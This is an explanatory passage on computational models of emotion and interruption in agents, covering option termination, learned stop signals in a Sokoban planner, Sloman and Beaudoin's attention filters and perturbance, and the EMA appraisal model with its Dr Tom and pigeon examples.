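The method ran into a difficulty that closely resembles the finite-state argument. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that options trained only for reward tend to disappear in the long run, because the best possible behaviour in these problems never requires anything longer than a single action. An agent that can reconsider everything at each step for free has no need of lasting courses of action, and so nothing to interrupt. The remedy that *When Waiting is not an Option* introduced was a deliberation cost, $\eta$. The agent then has a reason to switch only when a new choice is better by more than that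 margin:

$$V(s) - Q(s,o) > \eta$$

The idea draws on Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, the study of how agents choose with limited time and computing power. Simon also based his argument for interrupts on limited resources.

Learning when to end an option does not always help. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) compared option-critic agents with otherwise matching agents that ended their option at every step. The agents had to find a goal in a small world of four connected rooms, with reward only at the goal. With two options, learned termination cut the number of steps by 11.6% to 23.8% across five test conditions. With four, the difference was within 5% either way. With eight, learned termination increased the number of steps in every condition, by 11.1% to 37.0%.

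The comparison agents could choose again at every step, so learned termination could differ only by keeping an option going. The results therefore measure the effect of persistence, which helped with two options and hurt performance with eight. They don't show that the agents had learned to stop an option in an emergency.

An option-critic agent has a learned interrupt, but a designer built the place for it into the architecture, so it is weak evidence that end-to-end training would produce one unaided. The interrupt is also narrower than an alarm, because it ends one option and returns control to the higher-level policy. It responds the same way whether the agent has reached the door it was heading for or met a fire on the way, provided that choosing again is worth more than continuing in both cases.

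### Reasoning between actions

A language-model agent that reasons at length before it acts is much like the slow planner. The model may write for seconds or minutes, and each piece of text depends on the text before it, so it has plenty of unfinished work. But it usually receives new information from outside only after it has finished reasoning and taken an action. If a file it is reasoning about disappears in the meantime, nothing inside the model can respond, because no sign of the change has reached it. The surrounding software could stop the model and insert a warning, but that would be a dedicated mechanism outside the trained network.

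A language model can respond to its own text. Bush and colleagues compare the Sokoban agent's revision of its plans with self-correction in DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason largely by reinforcement learning, but they make the comparison in passing and did not examine DeepSeek-R1. A model that writes "wait" and changes course may have detected an error, or it may have learned that reasoning often contains such turns. To show that the model has learned an interrupt, an experimenter would have to find an internal signal that comes before the correction and show that the model continues with the faulty reasoning when the signal is absent.

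### Can training give a part a function?

Even a signal that stops other processes might not satisfy the 2005 definition. The definition requires that the signal's function be to detect trouble, and nobody assigned functions to the parts of a trained network.

Training could confer a function in much the way natural selection does. The heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump blood because selection preserved hearts for that effect. Training likewise changes a network's weights according to their effect on an objective. If certain weights have their present values because they stopped the agent from pursuing impossible plans, then their function is to stop such plans, whether or not anyone intended it.

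Taufeeque and colleagues provide some evidence that useful structure of this kind does not arise by chance. When two routes compete for a square in their network, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Cutting the connections responsible leaves both routes active. This arrangement appeared within the first 19 million steps of a 2-billion-step training run and lasted to the end. They also found signs of it in four other networks that they trained independently. Because the structure appeared early, persisted and recurred across networks, it probably helped the score.

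The parallel with selection has limits. Each training update adjusts all the weights together, so a response to danger could be a side effect of something else that improved the score. Repeating the training without the danger would help to settle this. If the response no longer develops, the danger was part of the reason training produced it. The objective matters too. *The Termination Critic* (2019) trains termination functions to make the outcome of an option predictable, separately from the reward. Such a function may happen to end an option when there is trouble, but it wasn't trained for that purpose.

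The opposing argument is that an alarm requires a detector that is separable from the rest of the agent. If detection is spread through everything the network does, there is no other process for it to interrupt, and the whole network has simply responded to its input. Without some such requirement, every network that reacts well to danger would count as having an alarm, including the fixed-time policy, which has nothing to interrupt.

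A part can be separable without having its own location in the network. In the Sokoban network, the signals for extending a route and for stopping it use the same channels and many of the same weights. The experimenters could still change the negative values at the walls without deleting the channels that hold the plan. Sloman did not require CogAff's alarm to be a separate component either. It seems reasonable to count a distributed response as a part if an experimenter can remove the detection and leave the other processes working. If every attempt to remove it also destroys the agent's ordinary abilities, the case for a detector is much weaker.

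### Disabling the trigger

This suggests a test for a learned alarm: find the trigger, disable it, and see whether ongoing processes run on when they should stop.

Taufeeque and colleagues have done something close to this. In the level with the dead end, they flipped the sign of the negative values near the second wall. The network no longer backtracked, and its plan ran straight through the wall. They then repeated the change on cases from 512 levels in which a planned square had lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. The change prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in channels for the more distant future, and in 48.9% of cases in channels for the next few moves. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in those channels, such as choosing between competing routes.

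The experimenters set the value to a positive number, which removed the stop signal but also encouraged the route to grow. Setting the value to zero would show more clearly what happens when only the stop signal is missing.

A second difficulty is that running on can look the same from outside as choosing badly repeatedly. Suppose an experimenter hides all signs of danger from a fixed-time policy, and the agent walks into a fire. No process ran on, because the policy chose afresh to walk forwards at each step. To tell the cases apart, the experimenter can also erase what the hidden state carried over from earlier steps. This should have little effect on a policy that chooses afresh, but it should disrupt a plan held in memory. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the carried-over values in the 59 path channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced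 it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The Sokoban network therefore has an ongoing process to stop.

The test also has to measure how many processes the trigger affects. The experimenter would clamp the trigger on with no hazard present and record what changes. An alarm should halt or alter several processes, such as the plans for all the boxes, the choice of the next move and the value estimate. A stop signal that only shortens one route would fail the test. The best agent to test would be one that plans over many steps in a world that keeps moving, where a hazard sometimes arrives before the plan is complete.

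## Attention filters and the loss of control over attention

An agent can stop for an alarm without losing control of itself. A walker who steadies herself on a loose rock can return to planning her route a moment later. But a thought can also come back after a person has decided to put it aside. To account for this, Sloman and his colleagues Luc Beaudoin and Ian Wright designed machinery that regulates which motives reach deliberation.

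*A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) sets out the design using an imaginary nursery. A "nursemaid" program looks after robot babies that can fall into ditches, run out of charge, fall ill or injure one another when crowded. The nursemaid can't see the babies, so simple robots called nannies watch them, report problems and carry out its orders. Several babies may need help at once, but the nursemaid has time to think about only a few of their problems.

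### How a motive reaches deliberation

Reactive processes generate motives while the nursemaid is busy planning something else. It can't assess each new motive carefully before deciding whether to attend to it, because careful assessment would use up the time it is trying to protect. Instead, each motive gets a quick score called its insistence, a rough estimate of how important and urgent it is. A filter compares the insistence $I$ of a motive $m$ with a threshold $\theta$, and lets the motive through only if

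$$I_m(t) > \theta(t)$$

The attention filter's threshold varies over time and rises when the agent is doing something important and urgent. Beaudoin and Sloman accepted that a filter fast enough to screen what reaches attention would make mistakes.

In their design, a nanny reports a baby that is close to a ditch, and the signal gets stronger as the baby gets closer. Suppose insistence is 1 divided by the distance in metres. The nursemaid is arranging to recharge a baby whose battery is nearly flat, so the filter's threshold is 0.6. A second baby wanders to within 5 metres of a ditch, which generates a motive with an insistence of 0.2, and the filter blocks it. At 2 metres the insistence is 0.5, still too low. At 1.25 metres it reaches 0.8, and the motive gets through and interrupts the planning. The nursemaid only then considers how much time is left and which nanny is free. It orders a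 nanny to pick up the baby, the reports stop, and it goes back to the flat battery.

Now suppose someone has covered the ditch, and the nursemaid knows this but the nannies don't. The baby at 1.25 metres still generates a motive with an insistence of 0.8. The nursemaid considers it, sees that there is no danger and rejects it. The rejection doesn't change the rule that produced the motive, so the next report produces a motive with the same insistence, which gets through the filter again. If a report arrives every 2 seconds and each motive takes half a second to reject, the nursemaid loses a quarter of its planning time.

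Meta-management can try to prevent this by raising the threshold. The motive still gets through at 0.75. A threshold of 0.85 blocks it, but would also block a report with an insistence of 0.82 about a baby in real trouble. A filter with different rules for different subjects could avoid this. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, allow for such filters and suggest that a parent may learn to let through any apparent threat to their child. They add that insistence need not be a stored number. In a trained network, it might exist only as the tendency of some signals to displace others.

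A motive's insistence can differ greatly from the importance and urgency that a careful assessment would find. Beaudoin and Sloman measure the urgency of catching a train by the time left before it goes, while the importance of catching it depends on the purpose of the journey. They also doubt that an agent could rank all its goals on one numerical scale, since a goal that serves health and one that serves friendship may have no common measure. The filter uses a single score despite these complications. Beaudoin and colleagues also distinguish insistence from intensity, which is how strongly a motive drives behaviour. In their most extreme example, a tune stuck in someone's head may be insistent without having any importance, urgency or intensity.

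### When the agent can't keep a motive out

In perturbance, a motive disrupts executive control, or tends to, even when the agent tries to prevent it. Executive control here includes planning, deciding and choosing what to think about next. Whether the nursemaid is in perturbance depends on what its meta-management can do. If it could raise the threshold to 0.85 but hasn't, it still has control. If it can't raise the threshold above 0.75, it is in perturbance, because the motive will keep interrupting no matter what the nursemaid decides. Perturbance can also continue while the motive isn't interrupting. For example, an emergency might push the threshold to 0.9 for a few minutes, but the motive would return as soon as the emergency ended.

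The philosopher Dan Lloyd gives an everyday example in *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*. While working on his reply to a paper about grief, he watched his one-year-old daughter open and close a cabinet door. He thought how terrible it would be to lose a loved one, felt a pang of love for her, and stopped thinking about the paper. Lloyd calls such feelings perturbances, but a single pang could be an ordinary interruption. It would be a perturbance if it tended to keep him from the paper even when he tried to go back to it.

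Beaudoin introduced the word "perturbance" so that researchers could study the state without first agreeing on what "emotion" means. Sloman later called the same state a tertiary emotion, adding it to his primary and secondary emotions. Beaudoin has since returned to the original term.

The group's definition of the loss of control has also varied. *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin, 1996) defines perturbance as a partial or total loss of control of attention. *Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Hudlicka and Hyniewska, 2017) defines it as a loss of control of executive functions, "not of attention". The change matters because a motive can affect planning without becoming what the agent plans about. Someone waiting for news of a sick parent may keep working on a tax return, but more slowly and with more mistakes. Simon identified emotion with interruption,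 whereas the 2020 paper treats interruption as only one form of perturbance. An experimenter who counted only switches between tasks would miss the other forms.

The designers included motive generators, insistence rules and a filter, but no component for producing perturbance. Beaudoin and colleagues therefore call perturbance "afunctional", meaning that it has no function of its own, although the parts that give rise to it do. The philosopher Margaret Boden, though sympathetic, read the theory differently. In a commentary that Beaudoin reprints in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, she praised the grief paper's message that emotions are essential to complex intelligence as "controlling and scheduling mechanisms". Sloman complained that people wrongly attributed a similar claim to him. In this design, the filter and the scheduler do the controlling and scheduling, and perturbance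 occurs when they can't do it well enough.

### Grief as a lasting disposition

Wright and colleagues used the design to interpret what bereaved people wrote about their grief. Their explanation starts from an attachment structure, the mental machinery a person builds around someone they love. According to the 2020 paper, this structure includes motives concerning the loved one, mechanisms that generate more such motives, rules that make the motives insistent, and plans.

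This machinery keeps working after the person dies. A widower may still get the urge to tell his wife about his day, and the urge is insistent because she mattered so much to him. Knowing that he can't act on it doesn't remove whatever produces it. Wright and colleagues describe grief as often a long process of mental reorganisation, during which the attachment structure reacts to the news of the death and causes painful perturbances.

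The nursery scenario shows why this might take so long. Beaudoin and Sloman wanted an agent to delete the goal of saving a baby when it learns that the baby has died, and to reconsider any actions that served the goal. An agent with a list of goals and a record of which actions serve them can do this quickly. The widower has no single entry to delete, and has to change the mechanisms that generate his motives and the rules that make them insistent.

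On this analysis, grief is so absorbing because insistent motives overload a deliberative system of limited capacity, and because detaching from the person requires thinking about the loss at length, which can keep the perturbance going. As a disposition, grief can last for months without being a disorder. Beaudoin and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't fit theories in which an emotion lasts a few hours at most.

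Wright and colleagues presented this architecture as an early step towards a better one and didn't claim that it is part of the human mind, so their analysis shows how a system could grieve, not how people actually do. In *Commentary on "Towards a design-based analysis of emotional episodes"*, the psychologists Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996) criticised the notions of perturbance and self-control. They also objected that the analysis reduces grief's role to a need for reorganisation and neglects its other emotional and motivational functions. For example, visible grief may bring help from relatives, whether or not it reorganises anything. Adding such a function wouldn't change the proposed mechanism, but would make it harder to treat grief as only a by-product.

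The same difficulty arises with limerence, the attraction phase of romantic love, in which the mind builds an attachment structure instead of taking one apart. One diarist quoted in the 2020 paper wrote that every thought returned to the loved one, however hard she tried to direct it elsewhere. Beaudoin and colleagues argue that showing such a state to a potential partner is an advantage, because it may be hard to fake and suggests commitment. If evolution therefore favoured people who became preoccupied in this way, this kind of perturbance has a function after all. Selection could then explain why people are so prone to some forms of perturbance, even if the architecture explains how it first became possible.

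### What the nursemaid programs implemented

The 1991 paper specified an architecture that Beaudoin was still implementing. His program, NML1, became one of several early agents that could set their own goals as their world changed. Wright's later nursemaid agent, MINDER1, implemented only part of the architecture, but perturbance still emerged in it. Wright and Sloman describe perturbance as a global processing state that is a characteristic feature of many states people commonly call emotional.

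The 1991 nursery specification doesn't include the kind of attachment that the grief analysis needs, which would grow around one particular baby and have to be dismantled after its death. The nursemaid has a disposition to look after each baby and, other things being equal, prefers older, faster and healthier ones. A baby's death produces a signal of fixed, high intensity, and the correct response is to have a nanny carry the body to the departure point. Too many insistent motives could overwhelm a nursemaid built to this specification, but it couldn't grieve in the sense that Wright and colleagues describe.

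Beaudoin and Sloman also planned to give the nursemaid its rules of thumb for assessing motives, and left learning those rules to a more sophisticated model. Training could set an agent's rules for both insistence and assessment. If reward depends on reacting quickly to certain events, training may make those events highly insistent, and they could stay insistent in a new setting where they no longer matter, as reports about the covered ditch do. The nursery doesn't test whether training has this effect.

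### Repetitive thought and the neglect of perturbance

Beaudoin and his later colleagues tried to interest psychologists in perturbance through research on "repetitive thought". The psychologist Edward Watkins used this term in 2008 for a wide range of thinking, including worry, depressive rumination, planning and mind wandering. He favoured it partly because it didn't depend on any theory, which Beaudoin and colleagues consider a weakness. Something must generate an intrusive thought and something must let it interrupt, but the term specifies neither.

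It also groups together states that differ in how much control a person has. Someone who plans a wedding for an hour every evening has repetitive thoughts about it, and so does someone who lies awake at three in the morning unable to stop planning it. The second person's thoughts could be perturbant even if they occur less often. Asking both people to think about something else might reveal the difference, but counting their thoughts would not.

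The 2020 paper applies the idea to insomnia. In bed, few other things compete with an insistent motive, and tiredness may make it harder to postpone thinking about it. Thinking about it can then keep it insistent. Beaudoin developed a technique in which people imagine a series of unrelated scenes, partly to interrupt this cycle. The paper leaves open whether the technique will hold up in thorough experiments. Even success would be weak evidence for this architecture, since many theories would predict that an absorbing distraction helps people stop worrying.

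In 2017, Beaudoin and colleagues complained that researchers had "virtually ignored" perturbance since 2010. In their 2020 paper, they suggested that this might be because the concept depends on a complex theory, the method is difficult and few people use it. They also said there that designers should explain what a mind can do before trying to predict behaviour. This order is reasonable, but it gives experimental psychologists little to test in the meantime. Beaudoin still finds that most theories of emotion omit the loss of control. He also reports that editors have selected the 1996 grief paper for a four-volume reference work on AI, dated 2026, so the neglect is not complete.

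### What a trained agent would have to control

An agent must have some control over its attention before it can lose that control. A trained agent would therefore need an internal state that represents what it is working on, and it would have to use that state to stay on the subject or switch to another. Selecting the right information isn't enough. In many neural networks, including most language models, "attention" refers to a calculation that weights pieces of information for use in the current step. The weights determine what affects the result, but they aren't evidence that the network monitors or corrects its own selection.

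The Sokoban network shows something closer to control when it moves in cycles before an irreversible push and so gains time to plan. It may be regulating how long it deliberates, or it may have learned to wait whenever the board looks difficult, which requires no information about its own planning. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by weakening the half-formed plan in the hidden state while leaving the board unchanged. Only a network that monitors its planning should then wait longer. Even a positive result would concern how long the network plans, not whether it can choose what to plan about.

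Memory-augmented agents, which store records and retrieve them later, may also have a counterpart to the attention filter. Many of them score each record by its similarity to the current situation and retrieve the highest-scoring ones. The score works somewhat like insistence, and a minimum score for retrieval works like the filter's threshold. An agent may keep retrieving a note about an abandoned task because its wording matches the present task, much as the nursemaid keeps hearing about the covered ditch. But similarity is not an estimate of importance or urgency, and if the designer fixed the minimum score, the agent cannot control the filter. To control its attention, the agent would need some way to intervene, such as marking the note as settled or lowering its score, and would have to do so because the note was getting in the way.

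A language-model agent can write itself an explicit record of what it should attend to, such as an instruction to finish the tests before returning to a billing error. An experimenter can check whether the instruction helps direct the agent's work or only describes it by reversing the order and seeing whether the agent then works on the billing error first. Self-monitoring would require more, such as the agent noticing that it has drifted to the billing error and using the record to return to the tests.

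### Lost control or ordinary distraction

Irrelevant input can make any agent perform worse, even one with no control over its attention. A flashing light may change the actions of a simple policy just because its weights respond to brightness. In perturbance, by contrast, a motive competes with what the agent is doing, and the agent's control over its attention fails to hold the motive back.

Suppose a warehouse robot has learned that a chime means a well-rewarded job at the other end of the building, and that a blue lamp means it should ignore chimes and keep sorting parcels. With the lamp on, it misplaces 2 parcels in 100 when there is no sound, 3 after an unfamiliar tone of the same loudness, and 10 after a chime, so sound alone accounts for little of the increase in errors. The experimenter then disables the internal state that keeps the robot on its sorting task. If errors after a chime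 rise to 30 while errors without one stay near 2, that state was partly suppressing the response to the chime. If errors after a chime stay at 10, there is no evidence that it was suppressing the response.

The robot might also have misunderstood the lamp. If it still expects a large reward for leaving, it is pursuing a goal it rates highly, and its control hasn't failed. The experimenter should check that its value estimate for leaving is low when the lamp is on. Errors that stop when the chime stops may be due to the sound, while errors that continue for many steps suggest that the robot is carrying something forward in its hidden state. Erasing the chime's trace from that state should then end the errors, even if the rest is unchanged.

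Telling a language model to ignore an angry email puts the email into the text that the model processes at every later step, and the model may keep mentioning it for that reason alone. Experiments on language models therefore need an additional comparison, with a text that mentions the email just as often but gives the model no reason to answer it. A model's statement that it can't stop thinking about the email is weak evidence that it has lost control of its attention, because people often write such things in the text that models learn from. Stronger evidence would be that the unanswered email made the model's other work worse even when the model never mentioned it, and that strengthening the model's control over its task reduced the damage without removing it.

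## How EMA derives emotion from plans and beliefs

Insistence, the score that gets a motive through the nursemaid's filter, is a single number, so it can't represent who caused a problem, whether the harm has already happened or whether the agent can do anything about it. Appraisal theories of emotion start from these kinds of judgements. An appraisal is an evaluation of how an event bears on someone's goals, and the pattern of judgements determines the emotion. The same election result can delight one voter, anger another and leave a third indifferent, because they want different things. The psychologist Richard Lazarus paired appraisal with coping, in which a person responds to an appraisal by changing either the situation or their view of it. This leads to a new appraisal.

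Marsella, Gratch and Petta write in *Computational Models of Emotion* that most computational models of emotion belong to this tradition. They contrast it with theories in which the evaluation comes after the feeling. In the psychologist James Russell's account, someone who meets a bear first undergoes a sharp change in overall feeling, then attributes the change to the bear, and only then works out what the bear means for their goals.

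Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella, of the University of Southern California, built EMA to control simulated people in training exercises. The name comes from Lazarus's book *Emotion and Adaptation*. *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* (2004) describes how EMA works as a cycle. The program builds a record of the agent's situation, appraises each significant event in it, and turns each appraisal into an emotion with an intensity. It then combines these emotions into a mood, picks one emotion to act on, and selects a coping strategy. The strategy changes the record or the world, and the program appraises the result.

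### The causal interpretation

Gratch and Marsella call the record the agent's causal interpretation. It covers past events, the present state of the world and possible future actions. Each action has preconditions and effects, and links show which actions make others possible and which would block them. Probabilities represent how likely the agent thinks an outcome is, and utilities, from −100 to 100, how good or bad it would be. The interpretation also separates actions the agent intends from those it is only considering, and includes guesses about what other agents prefer.

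One example of EMA at work is Dr Tom, a simulated cancer specialist. His patient Jimmy is eleven, has inoperable cancer and is in extreme pain. A human participant plays Jimmy's mother, who asks Dr Tom to relieve the pain. Dr Tom wants to help, and the program initially sets the chance of success at 95%, so the request causes only slight fear that he will find no way to do it. The planner then finds only one method, morphine, which Dr Tom believes will hasten Jimmy's death. Planning thus adds the threat of an earlier death to his interpretation of the situation. That outcome has a utility of −100 for him, although he believes Jimmy would rate it at only −20.

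For each significant outcome, EMA fills in an appraisal frame with the values below. Marsella and Gratch (2009) added expectedness later, in *EMA*.

| Variable | What it records |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the outcome has utility for some agent, directly or through its effect on other outcomes. The 2004 program ignored utilities of 1 or less in size. |
| Perspective | Whose preferences the frame uses: the agent's own, or those it attributes to someone else. |
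| Desirability | How good or bad the outcome is from that perspective. |
| Likelihood | The probability of the outcome. For past and present facts it is 1 or 0. |
| Expectedness | Low if no action the agent knows of could have produced the change, and otherwise high. |
| Causal attribution | Who deserves credit or blame. The 2004 program chose whoever carried out the action. A fuller judgement also considers intention, foresight and coercion. |
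| Controllability | Whether the agent could alter the outcome by its own actions, and with what chance of success. |
| Changeability | Whether the outcome could alter without the agent's intervention. |

### From appraisal to emotion

EMA uses simple rules to turn a frame into an emotion. An undesirable outcome produces fear while it is uncertain, and distress once it has happened or become inevitable (the 2009 version calls this sadness). Desirable outcomes produce hope and joy in the same way. Low expectedness produces surprise. An undesirable outcome that is another agent's fault produces anger, and harming someone else produces guilt. The 2004 version calculates intensity by multiplying two of the variables:

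$$\text{intensity} = |\text{desirability} \times \text{likelihood}|$$

At first Dr Tom thinks Jimmy's mother is unlikely to approve morphine, so he has only a slight fear of hastening Jimmy's death. He hopes she will refuse, although he is committed to the plan that needs her approval. When she approves, the probability that morphine will hasten the death rises to 90%, and his fear becomes 100 × 0.9 = 90. Because the program assigns her the blame for the outcome, his anger is also 90 by the same rule.

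EMA keeps the good and bad effects of an action in separate frames, whereas a conventional decision-making program would add them together. Suppose a treatment has a 90% chance of an effect with a utility of 80 and a 90% chance of another with a utility of −80. Its expected utility is zero, the same as for a treatment with no important effects, but EMA produces hope of 72 and fear of 72. Gratch and Marsella explain in *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* that they deliberately kept the effects separate so that an agent can feel both emotions and focus on either.

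Some steps in a plan matter only because of what they lead to. Dr Tom has no direct preference about whether Jimmy's mother approves the morphine, but her approval makes Jimmy's death more likely. EMA gives such a step a utility that depends on how much it changes the chance of the final outcome. Suppose a goal is worth 80, and the plan has a 90% chance of working once one step is complete. If the agent would otherwise have only a 25% chance of completing that step, the step is worth 80 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 54. If the chance would be 90% anyway, the step is worth about 7, so losing a step that is easy to replace causes little emotion.

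Many frames exist at once, and EMA chooses among them based on what the agent is thinking about. When the planner or the language system consults part of the interpretation, the frames attached to that part come into focus. The most intense one determines the agent's expression and its next coping response. Mood also influences this choice. EMA adds up the intensities of all current emotions of each type, converts each total to a number between 0 and 1, and adds that number to the intensity of matching frames. Because utilities run to 100, such a small addition would change the choice only when frames are nearly tied, unless the program rescales the numbers.

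Mood in EMA also depends entirely on current appraisals. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's example, someone frightened by the sound of a door stays vigilant for a while afterwards, but EMA's mood would stay fearful only while its interpretation still contained something to fear.

The emotion labels help the program choose facial expressions and calculate mood, but the values in the frame determine how the agent copes. Removing the label "fear" would therefore leave most of the agent's coping intact, while holding the likelihood of every threat at zero would remove both the fear and its effects on behaviour.

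### How coping changes the interpretation

To cope, EMA looks for whatever produced the appraisal in focus and tries to preserve or change it. The 2009 version has twelve strategies:

| Strategy | What it alters | When EMA favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Seek information | Adds an intention to monitor an uncertain or unexpected fact | Control is high |
| Suppress information | Adds an intention not to monitor a fact | Control is low, or the fact is clear |
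| Shift responsibility | Moves blame or credit to or from another agent | Control is low |
| Wishful thinking | Makes a good outcome more probable or a bad one less probable, or assumes that someone will step in | Control is low |
| Distancing | Lowers the utility of a goal under threat | Control is low |
| Positive reinterpretation | Raises the utility of a good side-effect | Control is low |
| Planning | Adds an intention to act, and may start a search for the steps needed | Control is medium or high |
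| Seek instrumental support | Adds an intention to get another agent to act | Control is medium or high |
| Make amends | Adds an intention to repair harm the agent has done | The repair is likely to work |
| Procrastination | Postpones an intention | Control is moderate or low, but things may change anyway |
| Resignation | Removes the intention to reach a goal | Control is low |
| Avoidance | Starts an action that gets the agent away from a threat | The threat is uncontrollable |

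Resignation is easy to confuse with distancing, but only distancing changes the agent's preference. After resigning itself to a loss, the agent still prefers the outcome it has given up, but the planner stops working toward it, so the loss comes into focus less often. The agent can drop the outcome from its planning quickly, which the grieving widower couldn't do.

Dr Tom copes by wishful thinking. He tells himself that morphine doesn't always hasten death and that Jimmy may be an exception. If this lowers his estimate of the risk from 90% to 60%, his fear and anger both fall from 90 to 60, although nothing about Jimmy has changed. His behaviour may change too, because the planner may not guard against a threat that now seems less likely.

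Gratch and Marsella limit these changes because an agent that could believe whatever it liked would soon be useless. Each use of a strategy moves a probability or utility by a small amount, within a range the user sets, and contrary evidence reverses the change. They consider this far from a complete solution. They also suggest that such distortions may be adaptive in people, for example by reducing stress or strengthening relationships.

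Appraisals in EMA affect how an agent interprets questions, speaks and gestures, as well as what it does next. In one army training exercise, a vehicle from the trainee's unit has collided with a civilian car and badly injured a boy. The trainee arrives and asks a simulated sergeant what happened. The most recent event is the trainee's arrival, but the program interprets the question as being about the accident because the accident has the most intense appraisal. If the sergeant is coping by shifting responsibility, he says the other driver rammed them and gestures dismissively towards her. Appraisals also influence which plan he prefers and when he starts a conversation. Because the same appraisals change so many processes, they come close to forming a global control state.

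### A pigeon in the laboratory

Marsella and Gratch used an accident in their laboratory to show how emotions can change within seconds. They were filming actors for a study of gestures when a pigeon flew in through the window. Within 2.6 seconds, one actor raised her eyebrows, backed away and lifted the umbrella she was holding as if to hit the bird, then lowered it, covered her mouth and moved forward to help, apparently smiling.

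In the simulation of the scene, the first event is a sound. No action the agent knows of could have caused it, so expectedness is low, which produces surprise. The agent copes by seeking information, so it turns towards the sound. After 200 milliseconds it perceives a bird approaching, which is also unexpected and produces more surprise.

So far, EMA has appraised only what the agent perceives. The agent now infers that the bird may attack, which adds a possible injury to the future part of the interpretation. The injury is undesirable and uncertain. Hitting the bird might prevent it, but the bird is too close for a proper swing, so controllability is low. The result is fear, and the agent copes through avoidance by running away.

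As a side effect of running, the agent is far enough away after 300 milliseconds to use the umbrella. The possible injury is as bad as before, but the agent has more control over it, and in Marsella and Gratch's account fear gives way to anger. The planner adds raising the umbrella and then striking the bird to the interpretation. The agent knows how to do this, so the plan produces hope.

As the agent starts to raise the umbrella, the bird gets caught in the other actor's hair. The probability of an attack drops to zero, so the agent now appraises the threat as negligible. But the bird may be hurt. The agent considers this undesirable and can do something about it, so it abandons the umbrella and goes to help.

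EMA used the same appraisal rules throughout. Surprise came early because it required only a new observation. Fear came later because it required an inference, and anger could arise only after the agent had moved.

The model wrongly labels the last emotion, the reaction to the trapped bird, as anger. The video suggests concern, and Marsella and Gratch propose adding rules for fear on another's behalf. Their treatment of anger is also inconsistent. Their emotion rules require low controllability for anger, but in the simulation the agent becomes angry when its control increases.

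The match with the video is only modest evidence for the model. Marsella and Gratch used the same recording to set the delay before the agent notices the bird, and they wrote a special rule for inferring the attack because EMA couldn't recognise intentions. They offered the simulation as an illustration of how the model works and didn't claim to have reconstructed what the actor thought.

### One level of appraisal or several?

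Other appraisal theorists explain quick and slow emotions by proposing more than one kind of appraisal. Klaus Scherer distinguishes innate, learned and deliberative levels. He also argues that people judge, in a fixed order, whether an event is relevant, what it implies, whether they can cope with it, and how it fits their standards. One reason for this order is that it avoids wasting effort on analysing events that don't matter. The pigeon episode fits the sequence well, moving from surprise to fear, then readiness to fight, then concern for the bird. Craig Smith and Leslie Kirby propose two processes that run in parallel, a fast one based on memory and a slower one based on reasoning.

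Marsella and Gratch think these theories confuse appraisal with inference. An agent may take time to work out that a bird might attack, but it can then evaluate the possible injury quickly. They built EMA on Soar, a general cognitive architecture that carries out deliberate steps one at a time but lets simple rules fire in parallel. EMA's appraisal rules fire in parallel, so they respond as soon as the agent's interpretation changes. When the facts behind an appraisal no longer hold, Soar automatically withdraws it.

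Marsella and Gratch accept that appraisals usually occur in a particular order, but deny that the order is fixed. In their simulation, the agent has to infer the threat before it can judge whether the threat is controllable. Someone who already had an umbrella raised at the right distance might judge the threat and their control over it at the same time. EMA would then allow anger without earlier fear, while under a fixed-sequence theory the person would still appraise the implications first. Comparing the two situations might help decide between the theories.

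The order of emotions in a single episode can't show whether appraisal uses one level or several. Marsella and Gratch point out that a theorist with several interacting processes can fit almost any episode by changing what each process does, and they include EMA in this criticism. They add that all three theories make similar predictions about timing. Their case for a single level therefore rests mainly on its simplicity.

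Marsella and Gratch argue against Scherer and against Smith and Kirby, but their model also offers an alternative to Sloman's account, which separates emotions triggered by perception from those triggered by deliberation. In EMA, the same appraisal rules would produce both the jolt someone feels at a loud bang and a climber's apprehension about an imagined fall. The two cases differ only in which process added the event to the causal interpretation.

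Sloman's separate triggers have an advantage when there is very little time to react, as there may be for a walker on an unstable rock. A reactive alarm can respond to a pattern without representing goals or probabilities. EMA can't respond to an event until some process has added the event to its interpretation, however fast the appraisal that follows. Its avoidance strategy is meant to cover reflexes such as freezing, but that strategy also depends on an appraisal.

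Damage should also affect the two designs differently. If one appraisal process serves every emotion, disabling it should eliminate both the response to the bang and the climber's apprehension. If perception and deliberation have separate triggers, an agent could lose one response and keep the other. An experimenter could test this in a trained agent by suppressing the internal signal that makes it flee from a visible threat and checking whether it still avoids threats it only predicts. If both responses disappear, the experimenter must also check that the agent can still move away for other reasons, because suppressing the signal may have disabled its ability to escape at all.

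### Comparing EMA with people

Gratch and Marsella designed a test of EMA using the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, which Meinrad Perrez and Michael Reicherts published in 1992. Respondents read about a stressful situation, such as an argument with their boss, and report how they would feel and cope. They then read updates that vary what they can expect and how much control they have, and answer again. Clinicians use the questionnaire to compare a person's pattern of answers with that of healthy adults. Gratch and Marsella planned to encode the same situations for EMA and compare EMA's appraisals and coping strategies with the pattern in the questionnaire.

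Marsella and Gratch published the evaluation in 2005. In a later summary, they report "good consistency" between EMA's predictions and human responses, including in stories that develop over time. The evaluation also led them to revise the model so that anger depends on controllability.

The questionnaire was a fairer test than the pigeon example, because people outside Gratch and Marsella's group had written the situations. But Gratch and Marsella had to translate each situation into EMA's terms, and their choices could affect the results. The human answers also describe how people imagine they would react, which may differ from how they do react, especially when events move quickly. Because the findings prompted the new anger rule, the rule's agreement with them can't confirm it. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that people have only one level of appraisal, since the rival theories could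 predict the same answers.

Other tests concerned how EMA's characters affect people. Fifteen military cadets tried the training exercise, and most rated the characters' behaviour as quite natural. Gratch and Marsella were also testing whether the characters' non-verbal reactions would sway people facing an ambiguous decision. Such results can show that a character is convincing or influential, but a character with scripted expressions might be equally so.

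### The designer's stock of beliefs and goals

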